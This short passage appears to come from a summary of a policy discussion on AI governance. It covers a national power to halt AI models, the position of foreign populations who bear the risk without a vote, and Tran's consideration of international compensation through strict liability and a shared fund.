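An American power to stop would protect people everywhere from the models it covered, but only Americans could vote for the officials who used it. Other countries would be in much the same position as the German villages near Stadel, bearing the risk without a vote on it. They would also remain exposed to models from countries with no such power. Tran examines what international compensation for AI harms might require, including strict liability and a shared fund, but stops short of proposing a specific institution because rivalry between states makes a binding agreement so unlikely.
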